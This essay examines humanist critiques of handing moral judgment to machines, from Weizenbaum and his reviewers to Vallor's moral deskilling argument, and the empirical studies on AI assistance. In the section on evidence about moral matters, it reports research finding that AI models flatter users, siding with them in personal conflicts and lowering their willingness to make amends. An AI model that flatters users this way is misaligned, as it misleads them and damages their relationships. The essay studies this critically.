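# Humanist critics on delegating moral judgment to machines, from Weizenbaum to Vallor

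## Where did the argument begin, and what did Weizenbaum say computers should not decide?

Humanist critics of artificial intelligence hold that some moral decisions belong to people and that handing them to machines does harm. The best-known early statement of this view is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The philosopher Shannon Vallor has since approached the theme from virtue ethics, a tradition drawn from Aristotle and others that explains right action through good character. Virtue ethicists emphasize practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what matters in a situation and act well on it.

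Moral judgment is working out what ought to be done in a particular case, all things considered. A judge does this when setting a sentence, and so does a daughter when deciding whether her father can still live alone. Delegation is letting a machine make a decision, or following its answer without judging the matter oneself. By that definition, an official who signs whatever the computer recommends has delegated, even if the rules give the official the final decision.

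Critics of delegation make three claims that are easy to confuse. The capability claim is that machines cannot judge morally. The skill claim is that people who delegate moral judgment lose the ability to judge or never acquire it, which philosophers call moral deskilling. The authority claim is that the decision belongs to people even if machines judge well. A better machine would weaken the capability claim but not the authority claim. It would probably make the skill claim more pressing, since people rely most on tools that work. Weizenbaum asserted both the capability claim and the authority claim, sometimes within a paragraph, and much of the dispute over his book is about which of them he was defending.

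### ELIZA and the automated therapist

Weizenbaum came to the question through ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966 that held typed conversations in English. In the introduction to his book, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he describes the program as having two layers, a language analyser and a script. The script was a set of rules like those an actor might use to improvise around a theme. With a suitable script, ELIZA could talk about cooking eggs or managing a bank account. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who draws patients out largely by reflecting their statements back to them.

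That choice kept the programming simple. As the radio programme 99% Invisible explains, ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and returned it in a short phrase or question. When that failed, it printed a stock prompt such as "please go on". When a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA repeated her words with the pronouns changed. When she mentioned her mother, it asked about her family.

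People took to ELIZA at once. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested storing the conversations so that he could examine them, users accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The anecdotes don't quite support that conclusion, since people also want privacy for a diary without supposing that it listens. In his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg similarly asks whether the users were confused at all, or found the dialogue useful while well aware that they were talking to themselves. The stories do show that people can confide in a program even when they know how it works. The New Republic's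 *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* pairs them with a recent case, in which the head of safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted about an emotional conversation she had just had with the product.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues proposed developing the method for hospitals short of therapists, and calculated that one time-shared computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. Human therapists would still help design and run the system. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of terminals, like telephone booths, where a therapy session would cost a few dollars.

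The picture of therapy behind the plan disturbed Weizenbaum. Colby's group had written that one could view a human therapist as "an information processor and decision maker" following rules about what to say when. Weizenbaum had assumed that one person can help another with emotional troubles only by entering into the other's experience of them through empathy. In his view, a psychiatrist who thought a parody of a single interviewing technique captured any of this had already come to see his own work as calculation, Weizenbaum's word for reaching a result by explicit rules, as a computer does. Weizenbaum thought the computer had made a mechanical idea of human beings, already widespread, seem more plausible. He found the same idea in Hannah Arendt's portrait of Pentagon planners who trusted formulas.

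### Who answers for "what the machine says"?

Four years before the book, Weizenbaum made an argument in *Science* that did not rely on psychotherapy. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) begins with two programs he does not object to: Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Both were based on explicit theories. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, which they can look up and dispute.

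Many of the programs that governments and armies relied on had no underlying theory. Weizenbaum's examples are the target selection systems of the Vietnam War and the Pentagon's war games. Teams of programmers had built these over years, adding one technique after another until they worked. By the time such a system came into use, most of its builders had moved on, and no single person or small group still understood it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had foreseen this in 1960, when he warned that criticism of a machine may come too late to matter.

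As a result, Weizenbaum argues, decisions come to depend on rules and criteria that nobody knows explicitly. The criteria also become hard to change, because anyone who substantially changes a system without understanding it is likely to break it, and by then the organisation can't do without it. Its policy makers still believe that they frame and answer the questions, but none of them can explain the answers, and anyone who objects has no theory to dispute. He concludes that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'". He recalls that his father used to end arguments with the words "it is written". A son could still read what was written, imagine its author, work out the author's values and disagree, but the Pentagon's systems had no author whose values could be worked out in this way.

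This is Weizenbaum's most durable argument on the subject, partly because it rests on so few assumptions. It is an argument against depending on programs that people don't understand, whether those programs are brilliant or stupid. It does not apply to Dendral, which passes the test.

The argument also overstates its conclusion, because responsibility does not vanish altogether. Weizenbaum says that the policy makers have "abdicated" their responsibility, and people can be blamed for abdicating. In the same essay he insists that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for their actions and the consequences. Whoever chose to rely on the system can answer for that choice, but nobody can give the reasons for a particular decision, and the person affected is left without them. Current writers on answerability start from much the same gap.

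### The psychotherapist and the judge

In the preface to his 1976 book, Weizenbaum argues mainly that human beings differ from machines and that there are tasks computers ought not to do, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". His main examples are the computer psychotherapist and the computer judge. In the key passage, which the philosopher James Moor (1979) quotes in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Weizenbaum calls it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer. He concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

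So a correct result is not enough for Weizenbaum. He has a point, because a defendant whom a court convicts by tossing a coin has a legitimate complaint even if he is guilty. But when Weizenbaum likens the computer's performance to a very sophisticated way of tossing coins, he assumes that a machine's grounds are no better than a coin's, which is what he has to prove.

The book makes two arguments, one conditional and one unconditional. The conditional argument is that since we have no way at present of making computers wise, we ought not at present to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Hardly anyone would reject that principle, but people can still dispute which tasks demand wisdom and whether a given machine has it, and the prohibition would end once a machine was good enough. The unconditional argument is that some acts of thought are for humans only, "however intelligent machines may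 be made to be". Weizenbaum wanted this stronger claim, and he criticised Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who was then the leading sceptic about artificial intelligence, for arguing only about what computers can and cannot do.

Summaries of the book often present its thesis as a contrast between deciding and choosing. The Social Science Research Council's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a programmable, computational activity and choosing as the product of judgment. The contrast in Weizenbaum's subtitle, between judgment and calculation, is a better guide to his reasoning. In the passage on the judge, he accepts that a machine can make the decisions but objects to our giving it the task, so his argument doesn't depend on a sharp line between what machines can and cannot do.

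Weizenbaum's prohibition applies to a machine of any intelligence, and he restates his reason in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He sees no way to bound the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, but its intelligence would have a different history from ours. People and machines learn from their dealings with the world, and a machine's dealings must differ from a human being's. The physicist Daniel Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, a letter defending the book, quotes the idea behind this: the problems an organism faces largely define it, and "man faces problems no machine could possibly be made to face". A machine's intelligence would therefore always be alien to ours in some parts of human life, even if it far exceeded ours in others.

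Weizenbaum wavered on how much of human affairs is alien to a computer's intelligence. In the passage that Moor quotes, that intelligence is "absolutely alien to any and all authentic human concerns", but in the reply to McCarthy it is alien with respect to "a certain range of human affairs". The broader claim is hard to defend, and Moor objects that outsiders can be competent. A visiting physician may treat the members of a tribe better than anyone born into it, and a computer that has never had an infection may still prescribe well for one. Moor's example is MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics and could explain how it reached its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its therapy recommendations acceptable. Sentencing has no such clear record of right and wrong answers, but Moor thinks one could still test a computer judge by the quality of its justifications,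 from legal precedents up to a theory of justice. He regarded it as an open empirical question whether any computer would pass.

The narrower version survives this objection, but its defenders have to say which affairs fall within the range. Moor also concedes that a group may reasonably keep certain decisions out of an outsider's hands, however competent the outsider is. This is the authority claim, and it helps Weizenbaum more than the talk of aliens does. Moor's own version is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, because we want them to work for our ends. His limit would still allow a machine that serves those ends well to decide court cases, which Weizenbaum's would not.

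Neither of them quite brings out a difficulty in the unconditional argument. It applies however *intelligent* the machine becomes, but it rests on the machine's lack of a human understanding of human affairs. If some machine came to have that understanding, the argument would no longer support the prohibition. To keep the prohibition even then, Weizenbaum would need a reason that does not depend on what the machine understands, such as the need for someone who can answer for the decision, or the effect on people of being subject to a machine's decisions.

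### Buchanan's reconstruction

Weizenbaum did not set his argument out in steps, and readers have complained about its looseness ever since. Sarasin (2022), rereading the book after four decades, found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory. The most careful attempt to state it formally came in the year of publication from a computer scientist at Stanford, Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. Slightly reworded, it runs:

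1. It is wrong to cause anyone to receive treatment as less than a "whole person".
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore those aspects of experience that no language can describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to set computers to deal with human affairs, that is, with tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The premise about whole persons is too strong. Buchanan's counterexample is voting, where we want officials to treat us as anonymous units. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum adds that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance from the patient. He asks only that the surgeon still see the patient, at some level, as a whole person, and that nobody push patients to see themselves as mere objects. This standard is more reasonable, and a computer might meet or fail it depending on how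 people use it.

The words "never" and "fully" both weaken the premise about understanding. Lederberg thought that the "never" was not open to scientific criticism, and that Weizenbaum supported it mostly by repeatedly asserting a personal faith. "Fully" sets a standard that people do not meet either, so requiring full understanding would disqualify human judges too. Weizenbaum himself says, in explaining why ELIZA had not solved the problem of language, that people understand one another only within shared contexts, and that they share even those to a limited extent. A judge from a comfortable home, for example, may have little idea of a defendant's life.

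The conclusion also needs a further premise, that anyone who lets a thing with partial understanding deal with a person is treating that person as less than whole. This is plausible in some cases, such as when a clinic leaves a bereaved patient alone with a terminal, but not as a general rule. Buchanan points out that pushing it too far leads to an absurd result, since even the worst human decision makers would count as better qualified than the best programs will ever be. He proposes a division of labour in which a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. A program also becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and open its assumptions to question. This answers the *Science* essay of 1972 quite well, but it does not address the unconditional claim, because Buchanan's version depends entirely on what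 computers cannot understand.

### McCarthy, Lederberg and the question of reasons

The most hostile reviewer was John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence who worked at Stanford and whose research the book criticised. Weizenbaum reports that McCarthy's central objection was to ask what is wrong with a machine's therapy if it cures people.

Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He believed that machine therapy would create an image of what it is to be human that was too harmful for our culture to accept, and that patients would learn to see themselves as objects. He could not see how anything that did this deserved to be called a cure.

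The comparison with lobotomy shows that relief of symptoms does not settle whether a treatment is good, but it shows less about computers. Doctors could examine a lobotomised patient and find the damage, whereas Weizenbaum cites no patient damaged by a program and only asserts that a program would "necessarily" do damage. His two worries about ELIZA are also in tension. Users alarmed him by taking a machine for a person, while the future patients he describes suffer because they know, at some level, that a machine is handling them. Both may happen, but they are different harms and require different evidence. Lederberg, who was himself sceptical about machine therapy, thought the sensible course was to find out whether it helped and was worth the cost. He observed that patients do most of the work of understanding themselves anyway, and that a machine might help them as a book does.

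Lederberg also objected on historical grounds to Weizenbaum's fear that people who think of human beings as mechanisms will treat them as mechanisms. The most savage tyrannies Lederberg could find, including Nazism, were certain that life contains some unique vital force, but believed that their own people had more than an equal share of it. This weakens the link Weizenbaum drew from a mechanical view of man to inhumane conduct, though it does not refute him, since cruelty can have several sources.

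McCarthy and Weizenbaum agreed on one point, that computers should not do what nobody should do. A few years later Weizenbaum gave computer scientists almost the same principle as a minimal rule, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) records as "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." This rule is much weaker than the book's thesis. It forbids the automated battlefield if the battle is wrong, but it does not forbid a computer judge, because people may judge.

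A second exchange, more directly about moral authority, began with Weizenbaum's claim that people who know who and what they are need not ask what they should do. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought someone would have to apply it to particular cases, and a priesthood would form to do so. This baffled Weizenbaum, who had been writing about the habit of running to experts and meant the reverse: "I don't believe people need 'expert' guidance on moral questions." If he is right, superior knowledge of ethics gives a machine no claim to anyone's obedience, since it gives a human expert none either. But he asserts this without arguing for it, and people do seek moral advice from those they think wiser without obviously giving anything up.

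Lederberg accepted more of the book than McCarthy did. He found one "persuasive kernel" in it, that compassion and judgment depend on a lifetime's experience of being human, "of having shared love". He thought it unlikely that machines would ever have that experience, and undesirable to offer it to them. He added that the people we trust for ethical leadership should have to justify that trust on the same grounds. He also warned against giving up responsibility for moral decisions, whether through "lazy delegation to machines" or through superstitious deference to superhuman abstractions. In *Weizenbaum book* (1976), an earlier text that he e-mailed to McCarthy in March 1976, he had written that those who deify machines deserve the human sacrifices that may result. He later mentioned, in *Weizenbaum book reviews* (1976), that he had changed one sentence after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended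 meaning, and it was very likely this one. He remained unpersuaded about which research to renounce, and did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in telling dangerous inventions from the rest. Speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, as Weizenbaum feared, but it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words.

Buchanan objected to how Weizenbaum defended his prohibitions. Weizenbaum had asked why scientists should need to explain their obligation to refuse research that he considered an attack on life itself, and had urged them to say no when an inner voice told them that an act was wrong. Buchanan replied that assuming one's own research decisions need no justification is as mad as treating people as objects. He argued that legislators and the public cannot decide sensibly about work that may bring great benefits if scientists will not explain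 why they stop or continue it. Because nobody can hear another person's conscience, he thought it gave others little reassurance to learn that a scientist had consulted it.

The objection is damaging because it closely resembles Weizenbaum's own complaint of 1972. He had condemned systems whose criteria nobody could state or dispute, and an unexplained moral refusal leaves other people in a similar position. Unlike the Pentagon's programs, the scientist who refuses can still be questioned and blamed, but that defence works only if he is prepared to answer. Weizenbaum never made this defence in the exchange. On 22 September 1976, while Stanford was preparing to issue the three reviews together, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to Buchanan that he was content to let his answer to McCarthy stand. He found Buchanan's review "sufficiently deep" that he would want to reply only after considerable thought,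 and he did not expect to find the time.

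## Does handing moral decisions to machines weaken people's own moral skill?

Weizenbaum feared that machine therapists would damage people's image of themselves, while Vallor is more concerned with what people can do. In a 2015 paper, she argued that technology can take away the practice through which people learn to judge and act well, and that moral deskilling may follow. Her claim is easier to test than Weizenbaum's fear because it concerns a change in ability. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly on skills that have little to do with morality.

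### Deskilling, from the factory to character

The word "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman described how industrial managers split skilled work into small tasks and built the craftsmen's knowledge into machines. The philosopher Sigurd Hovd explains in *Tools of war and virtue* (2023) that Braverman cared mainly about power. Engineers and managers came to know more, but ordinary workers lost control over their work.

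Vallor applies the idea to moral skill. In an earlier paper, *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she gives two reasons to regret deskilling. It can leave workers poorer and less independent, and it can destroy a skill that is worth having for its own sake, such as a craftsman's. She thinks moral skills are worth far more in this second way than craft skills are. She also concedes that computers have freed many workers from filing and copying for more demanding work, and that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question. Her argument has four steps:

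1. People acquire moral skills only through repeated practice, with good models and feedback.
2. Some technologies take over or disrupt the activities that provide this practice.
3. People who lose the practice lose the skill, or never acquire it.
4. Practical wisdom and good character depend on moral skill, so they suffer too.

The first step, taken from Aristotle, is that people acquire moral skill through practice. A child learns honesty by copying honest people and repeatedly telling the truth. In time she can judge for herself whom to tell, when, and how much. Even then she may use the skill unreliably or for bad reasons, so Vallor calls moral skill necessary for virtue but not sufficient. In the 2015 paper, Vallor compares it to a "scaffold or stable grafting site" on which virtue may or may not take hold. Hovd doubts that Aristotle believed in a separate skill underlying virtue. He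 does not press the objection, because Aristotle thought people acquire virtues by habit too, which is enough for Vallor's argument.

### Weapons, media and care robots

The first of three examples in Vallor's 2015 paper is automated weapons, where people lose practice in judging the use of force in war. Hovd retells a story from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre that shows the skill at stake. In 2004, villagers near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border spotted Scharre's sniper team, and a girl of five or six came up the trail with some goats to scout for the Taliban. The laws of war made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her.

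Vallor worries that soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons from a distance will not learn moral judgment. She argues that classrooms and simulators cannot teach courage or discipline, because success and failure have lifelong moral consequences only in war. She therefore doubts the usual safeguard of a human "on the loop", who watches the weapon and can stop it. A supervisor should have more experience and practical wisdom than what he supervises, but automation removes the setting where he would have gained them.

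Her second example is new media, where people lose practice in sustained attention when they juggle several screens and conversations. Steen's *How Multitasking Affects Ethics* reports a talk in which the communication researcher Clifford Nass said that ethical decisions require attention to the people involved and to the situation. The evidence about attention is fairly consistent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) reports that frequent media multitaskers are more distractible and have slightly more everyday lapses of attention. But people who are already distractible may be more likely to multitask, and none of this evidence measures how people treat others. The phone also makes no decisions for its user in this example, so Vallor's argument covers more than delegating decisions to machines.

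Her third example, the care robot, is the most detailed. *Rituals and Machines* (2019), a paper on Confucian ethics and technology, gives a full account of it. Vallor treats caring as a skill that requires knowing both what would help and how to do it in a way that comforts the patient. The second kind of knowledge comes only from experience with patients.

Suppose a nurse looks after an old man who has stopped eating. She tries different approaches and learns from his reactions which ones work. Then the hospital buys a robot that feeds him and talks to him well enough. The nurse now has fewer chances to notice that he turns away when someone hurries him, and she no longer learns from his reactions. If she is experienced, she may manage for years on what she already knows, but a trainee who arrives after the robot never builds up that knowledge. If patients come to like the robot as much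 as they like the nurses, people may also value human care less, which gives trainees less reason to learn it. On Vallor's account, compassion and patience depend on this skill, so they then have little chance to develop.

Vallor supports narrow care robots that relieve carers of tasks that overburden them physically or mentally. A robot that lifts patients may leave the nurse more time to talk to them, while one that does the talking takes away the practice that matters for moral skill. The argument has a gap, because the nurse can also practise patience with her children, friends and colleagues. The robot would deskill her only if caring for patients is a fairly specific skill, or if machines also take over many of her other dealings with people.

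### Technology that builds moral skill

Vallor calls the future of moral character ambiguous. Automation made some work skills worthless and created others, and she thinks technology could likewise either weaken moral skill or build it. In her view, technology shapes people's moral abilities but does not determine them. She doubts that the better outcome will happen on its own, because market and cultural forces do not currently favour it. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* she warns that machine expertise, real or apparent, will seem an increasingly attractive substitute for human wisdom, and argues that the acceptable use of AI is to support people's own moral and intellectual improvement.

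Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, suggests that an AI system could support people's moral decisions by filtering out distractions and pointing to ethical issues they would otherwise miss, while leaving the decision to them. He compares moral life to flying, where airlines use autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight but leave take-off and landing to pilots, who would otherwise lose the skill. People could likewise let much of morality run automatically, provided they handled the hard cases themselves.

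*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgment, cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues which found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. These abilities are closer to moral judgment than manual flying is. If the finding carries over, someone who leaves the easy moral cases to a machine may fail to notice a hard one. But Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgment as a finite resource. If they are right, people who hand over routine matters may have more of it left for serious ones.

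### Hovd's objection

Hovd agrees that technology can deskill soldiers but thinks Vallor misidentifies the cause. He reads her as treating military virtue as a distinct kind of virtue that only war can teach. In that case, civilians could not judge the conduct of their own army, and the US Congress would be as unable to oversee its generals as Vallor's supervisors are to oversee their weapons. Most soldiers could not acquire the virtue either, since few of them see enough combat to form habits. Their training has to build on moral skills they bring with them.

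Hovd illustrates this with one of Vallor's own heroes, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed Vietnamese people, Thompson landed between fleeing civilians and the advancing troops. Hovd points to his life before the army. Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a boy scout and active in the Episcopal church. We cannot tell from one biography how much each of these contributed, and Thompson was also there to see what was happening, but he probably did not need combat to learn that soldiers should not shoot children.

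Hovd argues instead that skills depend on their surroundings. When a basketball league changes its rules, a star can become an ordinary player without any change in his body or habits. New weapons can similarly change what an army is able to do, until people whose character hasn't changed no longer understand what they are taking part in. Hovd's example is the American drone campaign. Drones made air strikes cheaper and spared pilots the danger, so the United States could carry out many more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the strikes by arguing that nothing about the technology itself was unlawful and that the country had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this defense leaves out the scale of the strikes, including the harm to civilians who live with armed drones circling overhead. He expects this kind of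 deskilling mainly among military leaders, who are responsible for the campaign as a whole.

The objection weakens Vallor's weapons example most. She can no longer say that only war teaches soldiers to judge the use of force, though she can still say that decent recruits need practice in applying their decency to war. Hovd partly concedes this when he allows that they may have to learn new practical skills. His objection also changes which technologies should worry her. If soldiers bring their moral skill from home, automating one profession does limited harm as long as families, schools and churches go on teaching it. An assistant that people consult about everything could do more harm, because they would also consult it in the places where Thompson learned his moral skill.

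Hovd's own account describes a different kind of loss. His military leaders face a situation for which their abilities are no longer enough. They have not lost an ability through lack of practice, and more practice of the old kind would not help them. Both kinds of loss can occur, and Hovd calls his more likely, but he supports this with a single case and measures neither. *Rituals and Machines* also moves attention away from the individual, for a different reason. It argues that treating moral skill as a personal achievement makes it too easy to blame users for choosing the wrong technology. It proposes bringing shared rituals of good conduct into people's dealings with machines.

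### Evidence from other skills

The case for moral deskilling is that automating tasks in other areas of life diminishes our skill at them, so automating moral judgment may do the same. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description*, the plan for a research project on "moral automation", draws this analogy openly. But even the evidence from other areas is less settled than the analogy suggests.

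The best-known field study is an observational study of colonoscopy, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. It followed experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets out the published criticisms. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomized trial had found that this type of AI did not improve detection, so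 it is unclear why doctors would have come to depend on it.

If the drop is real, it is evidence that experienced professionals can lose a visual skill when they practice it less. Randomized experiments give firmer evidence on whether lost practice leads to lost skill, though over minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Half or slightly more of the participants worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant that had the answers ready, while the rest worked without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

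| Experiment by Liu and colleagues | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the skip rate in the second experiment. That experiment is the more trustworthy of the two on fractions, because in the first the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had copied their answers. With a fairer exclusion rule, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

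How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Because people chose how to use the assistant, the comparison does not prove that hints are harmless. It does fit Vallor's view that whether a technology deskills people depends on how it is designed and used. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school students. Help from GPT-4 during mathematics practice lowered the students' later unaided results, but a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

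These results do not show a lasting loss. The sessions took about fifteen minutes and the test followed immediately. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have lost interest once the help disappeared. The control group had also just practiced eleven or twelve more fraction problems unaided than the AI group had, so part of the gap may be skill that the AI group failed to gain. That would still count as deskilling in Vallor's sense, which includes never acquiring a skill.

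### Evidence on moral matters

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied AI advice about personal conflicts. They first gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model set up either to side with them or not to. On a seven-point scale, participants whose model sided with them rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng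 and colleagues, 2026) has three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

This bears on Vallor's argument about feedback. A friend who says "you were unfair to her" gives the kind of correction that moral practice needs, while a flattering machine tells users they were right. In Cheng and colleagues' exploratory analysis, the flattering model also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Since users preferred it, companies have a reason to build such models, which supports Vallor's doubts about market forces. But the experiments compared two AI models and included no group that thought the conflict through alone. They show that one conversation can shift a moral judgment, but not that anyone became worse at judging. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to people's stated trust and intentions.

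Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, has data on a separate question, whether people hand over value judgments in ordinary use. In *Who’s in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that they could lead users to distorted beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. The vast majority showed no meaningful risk. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The rate for value judgments was roughly 1 in 2,100, according to the summary *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, which would be about 700 conversations in the sample. Milder cases were much more common, and rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

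This evidence concerns the step at which a machine takes over the practice, and it suggests that any one conversation is unlikely to be a severe case. The figures don't show how many people are affected, since a person may have hundreds of conversations a year. The researchers also inferred the risk from the text of the conversations. The Decoder reports that users rated the worrying conversations higher than average at the time, but lower than average when there were signs that they had acted on a distorted value judgment. Some expressed regret, which suggests they had kept at least some ability to judge the machine's advice.

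No study described here follows people who delegate moral judgments for months and then tests how well they judge alone. Nor does any test Vallor's last step, from lost moral skill to weaker practical wisdom and character. A review by Žnidarič and colleagues, published in March 2026, suggests that such studies are missing across the field. They gathered 937 papers on how digital technology harms thinking, of which 584 were empirical and only 21 of those were about AI. Work on moral deskilling was mostly conceptual, with one quasi-experimental study in a classroom. They searched specifically for harms, so they are unlikely to have left out studies for reporting them, although their searches for starting papers ended in August 2025. A direct test would also need an accepted measure of moral skill. Cheng and colleagues had to rely on forum members' votes to assess personal conflicts, which don't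 have clear right answers as fraction problems do.

A machine could also make a society less moral without deskilling anyone. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, show this with a mathematical model of people who use AI agents to deal with one another. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do better if both cooperate but each gains by cheating a cooperative partner. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who prefer mutual cooperation but want to be fairly sure of the other side first. In the standard notation, *T* is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual cheating and *S* for being the one cheated, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit *b* from mutual cooperation, large enough that *R* + *b* > *T*. They cooperate if they think the chance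 that the other side will do so is at least

κ = (*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*).

For example, κ is one half when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the benefit is 3. If fewer than half the people are conditional cooperators, everybody cheats, and the cooperators earn as much as the selfish.

Ao and Wu then add a "moral AI", an agent that cannot cheat on its user's behalf. Others can see who uses it, so conditional cooperators can trust one another and begin to cooperate. Selfish people can see it too, and they cheat its users, who have given up the option of cheating back. The selfish now earn more, and the model assumes that types with higher earnings become more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls until nobody adopts the moral AI. Ao and Wu distinguish this evolutionary effect from an erosion of moral preferences within a person. More moral practice would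 not stop the decline, since nobody in the model loses a skill. Letting people refuse to deal with users of the unconstrained AI could stop it, because everyone might then adopt the moral AI and the selfish would lose their advantage.

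## Can a machine trained on human judgments make moral judgments of its own?

The moral AI in Ao and Wu's model cannot cheat, so it never has to judge anything. A machine that people consult about an ageing father or a quarrel with a friend would have to make judgments. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor argues that present systems cannot do this. She returns to moral deskilling in the book, but her central claim is that these systems reflect judgments people have already made and make none of their own.

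### The argument of *The AI Mirror*

Vallor writes about machine-learning systems trained on data about people. Story's *Review of The AI Mirror* (2024) gives as examples the algorithms that assist with parole and hiring or choose what people see online, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The makers of such a system adjust it against a large record of past cases until its outputs fit the patterns in them, rather than giving it a rule for deciding, for example, who deserves parole. A language model's record is text, so if someone asks it whether to report a colleague for stealing, it produces the kind of answer that people have tended to write.

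She calls this output a reflection because it looks like human thought but lacks what lies behind it. She points out in an interview with the magazine Nautilus that nobody brushing their teeth believes there is a second face behind the bathroom mirror. The reflected face has no warmth or depth. Likewise, a chatbot's tact is our own, which we put into the data. The reflection is also distorted. *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror* (Hudson, 2025) quotes her as writing that the data contain too much English and too much from young, white men in the Northern Hemisphere. The output may therefore look like the judgment of humanity, but it mostly reflects the judgment of the people who left the most records.

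Vallor writes that AI is "built to conserve the patterns of the past and extend them into our futures". Smith and Bakiner (2025), in *The AI Mirror*, put this line at the heart of her concern. AI extends those patterns when someone acts on its output. The Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped in 2018 because it ranked women lower. If Amazon had relied on the tool, its new hires would have resembled its previous ones, and the data used to train the next tool would have repeated the same pattern.

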